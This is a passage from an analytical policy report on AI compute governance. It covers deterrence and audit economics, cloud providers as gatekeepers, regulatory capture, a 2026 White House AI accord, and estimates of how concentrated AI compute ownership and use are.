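Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), supplies the usual way to work out how this affects behaviour. He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If a company gains g from breaking the rule and has a probability p of being caught and fined f, the offence earns it g − p × f on average. A company that cares only about its average profit is therefore deterred only if f is greater than g / p.

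With five operators, a violator is certain to be fined, so any fine larger than the gain from the violation is enough to deter it. With 500 operators, the probability of being fined is 0.02, so the fine has to be more than 50 times the gain.

A regulator may not be able to collect a fine that large. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) assumes that a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth. If an operator is worth W, fines can deter it only when g / p is less than W, so the gain g must be less than pW. With 500 operators, p is 2%, so fines can't deter a violation that gains the company more than 2% of what it is worth.

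The 500 operators are also worth less individually. Suppose that the whole industry is worth $1 trillion, split equally.

| Number of operators | Chance of detection in a year | Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain | Worth of each operator | Largest gain a fine can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $50 million | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 50 | 20% | $250 million | $20 billion | $4 billion |
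| 500 | 2% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | $40 million |

Once there are more than ten operators, the largest gain that a fine can deter is inversely proportional to the square of their number. With ten times as many operators, each is a tenth as likely to be audited and has a tenth as much to lose, so the largest gain a fine can deter is a hundredth of what it was.

A $50 million gain is realistic. At the H100 rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $520 million, so an operator with a 10% profit margin would earn about $52 million by hosting one without disclosing it. In this example, a fine could deter every operator if there were five, but none if there were 500.

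The figure of 50 is probably too high, because it assumes that every audit costs the same. With the earlier values of F and V, auditing one of five operators costs $5 million, so ten audits cost $50 million. Auditing one of 500 costs $1.04 million, so the same budget pays for about 48 audits. The chance of detection rises to almost 10%, so the fine needs to be a little over ten times the gain. That is still a big disadvantage, but its size depends on F, which regulators would have to estimate.

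An audit of a very large company is also more likely to miss something. Suppose it finds a breach 30% of the time, against 90% for a small operator. Two audits a year would still catch the large company about half the time, so the fine would need to be about twice the gain. With ten audits spread over 500 small operators, the fine would need to be 56 times the gain. Missed breaches change the comparison much less than cost does.

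In practice, regulators would target their audits. They could start with operators whose electricity use doesn't match their billing records, or with tips from employees. This would make them more likely to catch a guilty operator than auditing at random, but somebody would first have to collect the records from all 500 operators.

Polinsky and Shavell analyse prison sentences as well as fines. Prison can deter people who couldn't pay a large enough fine, but it costs the state money to impose. For a small operator, losing its chip supply might be worse than any fine. Both penalties depend on detection. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity, though he says none of the prominent theories explains why. If that belief is right, a regulator can't fully make up for infrequent visits with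 harsher penalties.

### Operators as gatekeepers

In the audit example, the operator breaks the rules. But much of compute governance relies on the operator's help against someone else, usually a developer. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) studies laws that hold private parties liable because they could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Debates about such liability often concern accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

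Gatekeepers, such as companies that rent out compute, are useful when fines don't work. A developer might be too poor to pay a large fine, or beyond the reach of the courts, but it still can't train a frontier model if nobody will rent it the machines. Refusing to rent can also prevent harm that a fine would only punish afterward.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) defines a regulatory intermediary as anyone who acts alongside a regulator to affect how regulated firms behave, a group that includes gatekeepers. Regulators use intermediaries for their operational capacity, expertise, independence or legitimacy. Cloud providers plainly have the capacity and expertise for the roles that Heim and colleagues propose, but their independence is much more doubtful.

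Heim and colleagues point to airlines, telecoms companies and banks as precedents. Airlines keep records on passengers, check their identities and deny boarding when the rules require it. Some governments make telecoms companies keep data on their customers' activities for a fixed period. International standards require banks to verify customers and act against illicit money flows. These examples show that governments can impose such duties, but not that there must be few gatekeepers, since each of these industries has far more than five firms.

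When there are fewer compute providers, a developer is less likely to find one willing to host a forbidden training run. If each provider has a 1% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is about 5% with five providers and over 99% with 500. Some of the 500 would be too small to host the run, but the developer needs only one that is both willing and large enough.

That calculation treats each provider's decision as independent. Five providers that compete for the same few customers might relax their checks together, and then it would matter little that there are only five. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If any of them cut off its partner, it would lose rental income and perhaps some of the value of its stake.

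Abbott and his coauthors warn that an intermediary may become too responsive to the firm it is checking if that firm pays it, especially if the firm can threaten to go elsewhere. In a follow-up, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress that it matters how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. A developer chooses and pays its own cloud provider, so both concerns should worry a regulator that relies on cloud providers as intermediaries.

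Credit ratings show what can go wrong even when there are few gatekeepers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators relied on a handful of rating agencies to judge how risky certain investments were, and used the ratings to set how much capital banks had to hold. The agencies' customers included the companies whose products they rated. Abbott and colleagues note that many observers later concluded that the agencies had favoured private interests and failed spectacularly. They also describe a case from factory inspection, where far more firms compete. Private auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before a disastrous fire there in 2012. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that gatekeepers need to be independent even when there are few of them.

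Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they have no separate gatekeeper. A comparable case of self-policing is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, in which a trade association sets environmental and safety standards for its own members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared American chemical companies inside and outside the programme. They found no sign that membership sped up environmental improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so the result is weak evidence about self-policing backed by outside inspection.

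When a company is both operator and developer, the regulator has to do the checking itself or appoint someone independent. This is manageable when only a handful of such companies exist, because few audits are needed. This benefit doesn't depend on operators acting as gatekeepers.

### How a few firms can resist a regulator

Having only a few firms to watch makes a regulator's job easier, but it also makes it easier for those firms to lobby together. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gets a bigger share of the benefit. Suppose a lobbying campaign would cost $10 million and save the industry $100 million by weakening a reporting rule. With five equal operators, each would save $20 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. With 500, each would save $200,000, so none would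 pay for it alone and each would prefer that others paid.

Trade associations partly solve this problem for large groups, so 500 operators could still coordinate to some extent. But five companies can agree on a position in one phone call and quickly notice if one of them isn't contributing.

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is meant to oversee. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries often seek out regulation because they can use it to keep competitors away. For that reason, large operators might welcome a duty to verify customers. If compliance costs $5 million a year whatever the firm's size, a hyperscaler would barely notice, but the expense might stop a new cloud company from opening. The rule could then help preserve the small number of operators it depends on. Heim and colleagues expect their own proposals to have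 little effect on competition, because the duties would fall only on providers able to host very large AI workloads. That seems right while the thresholds stay high, but the November 2026 remote-access rule reaches much smaller companies.

Operators also know more than the regulator about how their systems work. Inspectors who audit the same five companies twice a year should narrow that gap as they get to know each one well. But they would also get to know the staff, and might hope to work there one day. A regulator with only five companies also has little to compare them with. If one company claims that it can't measure how busy its chips are, the regulator can ask only four others, all of which may prefer the same answer. With 500 operators, a few would probably be willing to show that it can be done.

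#### When a firm is too important to shut down

If the five US hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, they own an average of about 14% each. Several of them also run ordinary software for hospitals, banks and government departments. A regulator could threaten to shut one down, but the company would have good reason to doubt the threat.

The deterrence formula can include this doubt as s, the chance that officials impose the penalty on a company they have caught. The condition becomes p × s × f > g. With five operators, p is 1. But if officials would carry out a shutdown only one time in 50, the threat deters no better than the same penalty, always imposed, would against 500 operators whom the regulator audits once each in 50 years.

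Banking gives some evidence that a large company's size can protect it from the most drastic penalties, though not from large fines. In 2012 HSBC admitted serious failures in its controls against money laundering and paid about $1.9 billion, while US prosecutors deferred criminal charges. The next year Eric Holder, then attorney general, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might harm the economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to jail.

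A regulator of large operators needs penalties that it would actually use, such as a fine, a delay to the company's next data centre, or an order to stop serving one customer. A regulator of small operators could close any one of them without much disruption, but it would seldom know which one to close.

### The White House accord

The voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 is a recent test of what can be achieved when there are only a few operators. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

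The accord was easy to negotiate, and its signing followed a private lunch at the White House. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg suggested the agreement to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. It's hard to imagine 500 companies agreeing on a text so informally. But if the reports are correct, the head of a company the accord covers wrote the first version of its rules, which is close to what Stigler would have predicted.

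The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure its systems don't break into other computers. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

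The accord does less to help the government see what is happening. Under the four layers, the reports go to each company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor, which was the weakness in the ratings market. If the six companies used six different tests, even a regulator that could read every report would also find it hard to compare them.

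The accord isn't legally enforceable and gave the government no new power to compel the companies, though it leaves room for later laws to adopt its measures. According to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Trump called it "morally" binding and stressed that the industry would police itself. He suggested that a committee might oversee the companies, but it was unclear whether they would have to follow its decisions.

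Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the largest owners of compute, weren't among the reported signatories. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended without signing. Of the five US hyperscalers, only Google and Meta signed. The accord covers OpenAI but not Microsoft or Oracle, two of the companies that could cut off OpenAI's computing power.

This may just reflect the accord's purpose. Its commitments concern the development and deployment of frontier models, and none of the reported terms requires cloud providers to check their customers. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon were able to attend the lunch and leave without signing, with no reported penalty. When only six or eight members matter, each one that stays out leaves a large gap.

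The accord is weaker evidence about whether the government could have forced the companies to accept stricter terms. Trump favours light regulation, while Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both asked for government guardrails, so the mild terms may reflect the president's preferences more than the companies' bargaining power. Seven weeks later, the same administration introduced the remote-access rule, which applies to many more companies, most of them outside the United States. The government's control of the chip supply, which doesn't depend on the number of operators, gave it more power over hundreds of foreign data centres than it had sought over six companies in the accord.

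## How to measure the concentration of frontier compute

Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI notes that Oracle is reportedly buying all of the data centre's compute, and that OpenAI, which uses it, has no stake in the site. A count of buildings would list Abilene under Crusoe, a count of chips would list it under Oracle, and a count of AI developers would list it under OpenAI. All three would be correct, but they suit different policies. An assessor should count owners for export licences, operators for cluster reports and customer checks, users for duties like those in the EU AI Act, and sites for inspections.

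Most large owners run their own machines. For that reason the best available figures for operators are really figures for owners.

### Owners

The five US hyperscalers' 71% share in the last quarter of 2025 is based on who owns the chips. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. Epoch AI puts the same five companies' share at 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

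Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type reached customers from each vendor's revenue and average prices, because it has no register of chips to consult. It then divides the chips among the buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to those two companies because Epoch AI knew of no significant sales to anyone else through 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia says only that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers.

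To split that half, Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for each company and checks them against capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 21%. The analysts' figures implied 11% for Meta, but Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025 because 11% looked too low given how fast Meta's spending was growing. Epoch AI also allows for bulk discounts, since hyperscalers seem to pay 5–10% less per server than neoclouds, which gets them 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

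The method is sensible, but it relies heavily on a few analysts' estimates from 2024 and early 2025, which Epoch AI extended to the rest of 2025.

#### The unit and its limits

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. (The 990 trillion used earlier is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

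The H100-equivalent doesn't account for memory or software, so Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training. A brain-inspired chip without a fixed number of operations per second has no H100-equivalent at all, so an analyst would have to measure its owners' shares of compute in dollars or megawatts instead.

The data also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Including them would raise the hyperscalers' share a little. Smuggling probably affects the 71% less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. If that's right, most of the smuggled chips were never in the hyperscalers' total.

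#### Earlier and later figures

Some sources give a lower share. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the five companies at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (Network World, 2026) reported "more than 60%" on 10 April, but it used Epoch AI's analysis, so it isn't independent evidence.

Five days later, Epoch AI corrected a mistake. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Taking 5% off the total raises a share of 67.5% to 71%, so the correction explains most or all of the difference. Someone who compared the two versions without knowing about the correction would think ownership had become more concentrated within weeks.

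In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page on the hyperscalers' share of AI compute still ended at the last quarter of 2025, and the share could have changed considerably since then. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If it triples again in 2026, two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year will have been added since the estimate. If the hyperscalers buy only 55% of the new chips, their share would fall from 71% to about 60%.

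There is some evidence of a shift away from the hyperscalers. Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs, and Epoch AI expects it to own a large number of them by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has spoken of 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which is roughly 600,000 chips or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But the hyperscalers were planning to raise their capital spending by about 70% again in 2026, so their share may not fall.

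### Users

Concentration looks much lower when measured by the leading developers' share of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that the top five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute and puts OpenAI's share of the compute in operation at about 10–15%.

In September, Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired. The last column shows each estimate divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference figure for the compute in operation at the time.

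| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |
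| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

The shares depend on how long new chips take to install. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million of them were running; if it took two, about 12 million were. The five developers would have had 51% of the 12 million, though the true figure would be a little lower because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs, which Epoch AI derives from chip sales. So the five developers probably had less than half of the running compute.

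The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. But the cloud business also runs Google's Gemini models for companies, and Epoch AI counts that as DeepMind's use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%. The estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might increase the estimate by as much as a quarter.

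All five developers are American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says the leading Chinese labs would also qualify as frontier developers but aren't covered yet. A regulator that used the table as a list of everyone to watch would miss those labs.

#### How quickly the users' share could grow

Epoch AI also offers what it calls a naive illustration of how compute use could become more concentrated. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so after t years it is 20% × (4/3)^t. It reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

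The starting share of 20% is the top of Epoch AI's 15–20% range for the two companies. The fourfold growth rate is OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025, and the threefold rate is the world's in 2025. The result is very sensitive to the gap between these two rates. If the two companies' compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead, their share would take four and a half years to double.

They may well struggle to sustain fourfold growth, because long-term contracts already commit much of the world's compute to other customers. OpenAI forecasts that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth in its power capacity would slow from threefold a year to about 2.5-fold. Its computing speed would grow faster than its power capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

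If use became this concentrated, duties on developers would cover more of the world's compute, even if the chips had more owners than today. An unknown developer would also have less compute available for a large training run.

### Neoclouds, Chinese operators and state-backed projects

CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud. It had 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts two years later. By the end of 2025 it was running 850 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents, including chips not yet installed. That is about 4% of the world total, which probably makes it the sixth-largest owner. The company has told investors to expect about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

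CoreWeave's working compute roughly tripled in 2025, but so did the world's stock, so its share stayed about the same. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave can therefore multiply their capacity without making ownership any less concentrated.

The other neoclouds are much smaller. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to computing speed, those 15 average fewer than about 57,000 H100-equivalents each. Most would fall below the old US reporting threshold of about 100,000 H100s in one data centre, but the average one could hold the 20,000 H100s needed for a GPT-4-sized training run.

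Neoclouds also complicate the count of operators, because some of their biggest customers are cloud companies. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it out again. Epoch AI infers that Microsoft accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If Microsoft resells that capacity, only Microsoft knows who is using the chips, so it would make sense to count this compute under Microsoft for customer checks. This would move about 2% of the world's AI compute from CoreWeave to Microsoft, one of the five hyperscalers.

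Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers owns, and the share has fallen over time. The figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doesn't divide the 5% among companies, so its data can't show how many operators a Chinese regulator would have to supervise.

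State-backed operators are even harder to count. Nvidia says "sovereign AI", its term for projects that support another country's AI capabilities, made up about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. But Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects, and many of the owners are probably neoclouds. Adding a 15% "state" share to the neoclouds' share would count many chips twice. Publicly funded laboratories, such as the US national laboratories, also own large GPU clusters, but they use them partly for ordinary scientific computing.

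### Sites

The number of very large sites is less certain than the number of large owners. Epoch AI tracks individual data centres, but those it covers contain only a minority of the world's AI compute. One of them, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, serves Anthropic and held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Abilene site held about 250,000 in September 2025 and about 510,000 by March 2026.

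Dividing total compute by site size gives an upper limit on the number of large sites. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, there can't have been more than 64 sites with at least 250,000 each, or 160 with at least 100,000 each. The real numbers must be lower, since some sites are far above these sizes and a lot of compute is in smaller ones. Inspectors could probably visit every site with at least 250,000 H100-equivalents each year.

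The number of sites can grow while the number of operators stays the same. If Google moved its compute from ten campuses to forty smaller ones, a regulator would still have one company to negotiate with and one set of billing records to read. But the regulator would have more buildings to inspect, and perhaps none would reach a threshold that applies to a single data centre.

### Colossus 1: one owner, another user

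xAI expanded its Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, to about 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100-equivalents in total. Until the spring of 2026, xAI was apparently the only user as well as the owner and operator.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reports, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The chips stayed where they were and SpaceX, xAI's parent, still owned them. A count of owners would show no change at all. In a count of users based on the end-2025 estimates, Colossus 1 alone would take Anthropic from about 1.2 million H100-equivalents to almost 1.5 million, and SpaceXAI from about 0.6 million to 0.3 million. (Both companies were adding chips elsewhere, so their actual totals in 2026 were higher.)

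The deal would make little difference to cluster reporting, because SpaceX would still have to file the report. But Anthropic would now be subject to duties about any model trained at Colossus 1. Customer checks would also become useful, because a regulator could compare SpaceX's bills with Anthropic's account of how it used the cluster.

SpaceX isn't a neutral gatekeeper, though. It earns $15 billion a year from Anthropic at this rate, but it also owns a competing AI lab and might benefit from reporting Anthropic's mistakes.

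Other developers have since rented from SpaceX. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from it for $920 million a month starting in October 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI signed a smaller one. Any list of who uses which data centre can go out of date in a few months, so a regulator that needs current information would have to ask for tenancy reports.

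### Calculating the index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000.

Epoch AI's estimates give Google about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 25%, and Meta about 2.3 million, or 11.5%. The five hyperscalers together had 71%, which leaves about 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. How those three divided it doesn't change the index much. If each held 11.5%, the squares of their shares would add up to 397. If Microsoft held 25%, the most it could have held without exceeding Google's share, and Amazon had all of the remaining 9.5%, the squares would add up to 715.

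| Owner | Share of world AI compute | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 34.5% together | 397 to 715 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 21.9% together | 0 to 93 |
| Total | 100% | 1,180 to 1,591 |

The highest figure for "everyone else" assumes that none of them is larger than CoreWeave.

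The true value is probably in the lower half of this range. Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's sales and also had some AMD chips, which suggests that it owned around 3 million H100-equivalents. That would be 15% of the world total, well short of Google's share, and would put the index between about 1,200 and 1,350.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies generally describe a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated, and the whole range in the table falls inside that band. Under the 2010 guidelines, the moderate band began at 1,500, so AI compute would probably have counted as unconcentrated.

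An antitrust lawyer would also object to treating all the world's AI compute as one market. Customers can't rent the chips Google uses for its search engine, and Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made its estimates. A merger case would count only the compute customers could switch to, and the index for that compute might be quite different.

#### Why moderate concentration can still mean easy supervision

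Merger law is mainly about whether firms could raise prices or keep out rivals, which would usually be difficult in a market with ten equal competitors. But a regulator with the budget for ten audits a year could still audit all ten. An index of 1,200 to 1,350 corresponds to seven or eight equal firms, which is fairly competitive by antitrust standards but still a small number to supervise.

The index is a poor guide to the cost of supervising everyone else. Ten equal owners of the remaining 21.9% would add 48 points to it, while a thousand would add about half a point. The index would be less than 50 points lower with a thousand owners, but auditing everyone once would cost $990 million more, at the earlier assumed cost of $1 million per firm.

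A more useful measure is the number of owners with enough compute for a particular policy to apply. The remaining 21.9% is about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. It could include at most 43 owners with 100,000 each, the approximate threshold in Executive Order 14110, or 219 with 20,000 each, enough for a GPT-4-sized training run. At 750 each, about the amount that triggers the November 2026 remote-access rule, the maximum is more than 5,800 owners.

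These are upper limits, and the real numbers are surely much lower, but they show that a single market can have few relevant firms for one lever and thousands for another. An assessor should first count the firms above the lever's threshold, then use the hyperscalers' combined share to see how much compute the biggest firms account for.

### Common errors

Shares of the general cloud market, which people often use as a stand-in for shares of AI compute, measure revenue from services such as data storage and web hosting as well as AI. Amazon usually has the largest share, but Google owns the most AI compute. The shares also exclude Meta, which owned more than a tenth of the world's AI compute but didn't sell cloud services.

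Counting only Nvidia chips causes a similar problem. The five hyperscalers own around 60% of the AI compute from Nvidia chips but 71% of all AI compute, mainly because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) charts Nvidia GPUs by operator, which would make Google look much smaller than it is. The charts do separate deployed chips from those being installed and those only announced. A lot of press coverage mixes these up, even though a cluster that has only been announced can't be used to train models.

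Adding owners' shares to users' shares is another mistake, because it counts some compute twice. The hyperscalers' 71% and the five developers' 38% add up to 109% because most of the compute the developers use belongs to the hyperscalers.

Statistics with an "Other" or "China" category can also mislead. If an analyst squares the 21.9% as though one company held it, that share contributes 480 points to the index. The top of the range would rise from 1,591 to 1,978, and the market would seem highly concentrated even though hundreds of small owners hold that share.

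Power capacity and spending are only rough proxies for computing speed. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI, according to an estimate in an OpenAI memo, and about 68% as much compute. Its reported cloud spending for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year may explain part of the gap, but anyone who ranked companies by spending would badly underestimate Anthropic's compute.

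Finally, a data centre's location doesn't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes this limit in its own figures by country, since customers can use many of the systems remotely through cloud services. For example, Oracle reportedly rents AI compute outside China to Chinese customers. Neither a count of compute located in China nor a count of chips owned by Chinese companies would include that compute.

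## Which causes of concentration depend on the chip and which do not

The five US hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Whether a new kind of chip would lower that share depends on why they own so much. To separate the causes that depend on the chip from those that don't, suppose every operator kept its buildings, power contracts, loans and customers but replaced all its accelerators with a new vendor's chips. The large operators would lose some of their advantages and keep the rest.

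| Cause of concentration | What a new chip would do to it | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of scarce accelerators to large buyers | End it, if the new chip is plentiful | Reports of shortages; effect on ownership inferred |
| Volume discounts | End them, if the new vendor charges everyone the same | Estimates based on analysts' figures |
| Software tied to one vendor | End the old tie, perhaps start a new one | Inferred |
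| Fast links between chips | Depends on the new design | Measured for racks; effect on ownership inferred |
| Grid connections and power contracts | Little | Data on waiting times; cost of delay modelled |
| Land and construction | Little | Cost estimates; savings from size inferred |
| Cooling | Little, unless the chip runs much cooler | Company and survey figures |
| Cost of capital | Little at first, and it may get worse for small firms | A few published rates; size of the gap inferred |
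| Operating skill | Some of it becomes obsolete | One modelling study, paid for by a vendor |
| Large customer base | Little | Published prices; pooling gain calculated |
| Size of a single frontier training run | Little, while developers keep training larger models | Extrapolated from past growth |

### Causes that come with the chip

When a chip vendor has more orders than it can fill, it decides which buyers to supply first. It can plan production more easily around one buyer that commits to billions of dollars of chips a year ahead than around a hundred that each want a few racks. In *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, Jackson and Hogg (2025) find that demand for AI infrastructure often exceeds supply. According to SemiAnalysis's *How to Price a GPU Loan*, the main constraint on growth in 2025 was data-centre capacity, but by early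 2026 it was chip production.

Outsiders can't see the vendors' order books, so they can only infer that large buyers are served first. Nvidia may not want to favor them, since its biggest customers design rival chips. It has also started to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum revenue, which helps smaller customers grow. A new chip wouldn't necessarily end the shortage, because its first production runs would probably be small and its designer might need the same foundry as its competitors.

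Volume discounts are easier to quantify. Epoch AI estimates, as noted earlier, that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less per server than neoclouds. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* puts a typical hyperscaler's price for a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs, at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. An unsigned estimate, *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, converts the $3.9 million to $32,500 per kilowatt and suggests that smaller buyers may pay up to $40,000. That would be 23% more, but the higher figure also includes spare parts and system assembly, so 23% is better read as an upper limit on the gap.

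An operator can save more by designing its own chip than by getting any discount. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $35 billion to build, with GPUs making up 39% of that cost and Nvidia's gross profit alone about 29%. Using ASICs instead would save about 19% of the total, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Jackson and Hogg note that only the largest technology firms have used their own ASICs for AI, and that designing an advanced chip takes years, thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars.

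The cost of designing a chip doesn't fully explain why so few firms design their own. On Bernstein's figures, the saving is about $6.7 billion per gigawatt, so a $500 million design that worked well would pay for itself in the first 75 megawatts. Some neoclouds are much bigger than that, but they may lack the engineers to write software for a new chip, or a place in the foundry's queue.

Software is harder to assess. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retuning code. This work costs about the same however many chips will run the new code. If it cost $100 million, it would add less than 0.4% to the cost of $26 billion of servers but 38% to the cost of $260 million of servers. Large operators therefore have an advantage whenever the chip changes.

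CUDA probably helps small operators while the chip stays the same, because a customer can move its code from Microsoft to a neocloud with little trouble if both rent out Nvidia GPUs. Dependence on CUDA therefore adds more to concentration among chip vendors than among operators, and a new chip that ended that dependence might favour the operators with the most programmers. There seems to be no good measurement of either effect.

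Fast links matter because chips that share a job have to keep exchanging results, and they sit idle when messages arrive late. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* finds in public benchmarks that eight-GPU systems reach a "scaling ceiling" on frontier-size models once the work spreads beyond one machine, while the 72-GPU rack appears to avoid it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* finds that, at three matched response speeds on a large Chinese model, the rack produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) for $0.08 to $0.11, compared with $0.59 to $2.18 for H100s. The rack also has newer chips, so the links don't account for the whole difference.

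These results show that 72 linked chips outperform 72 separate ones, but companies smaller than hyperscalers can also buy a $3.9 million rack. The links favour large operators only for jobs that need thousands of racks, mainly frontier training.

### Causes that stay with the site and the company

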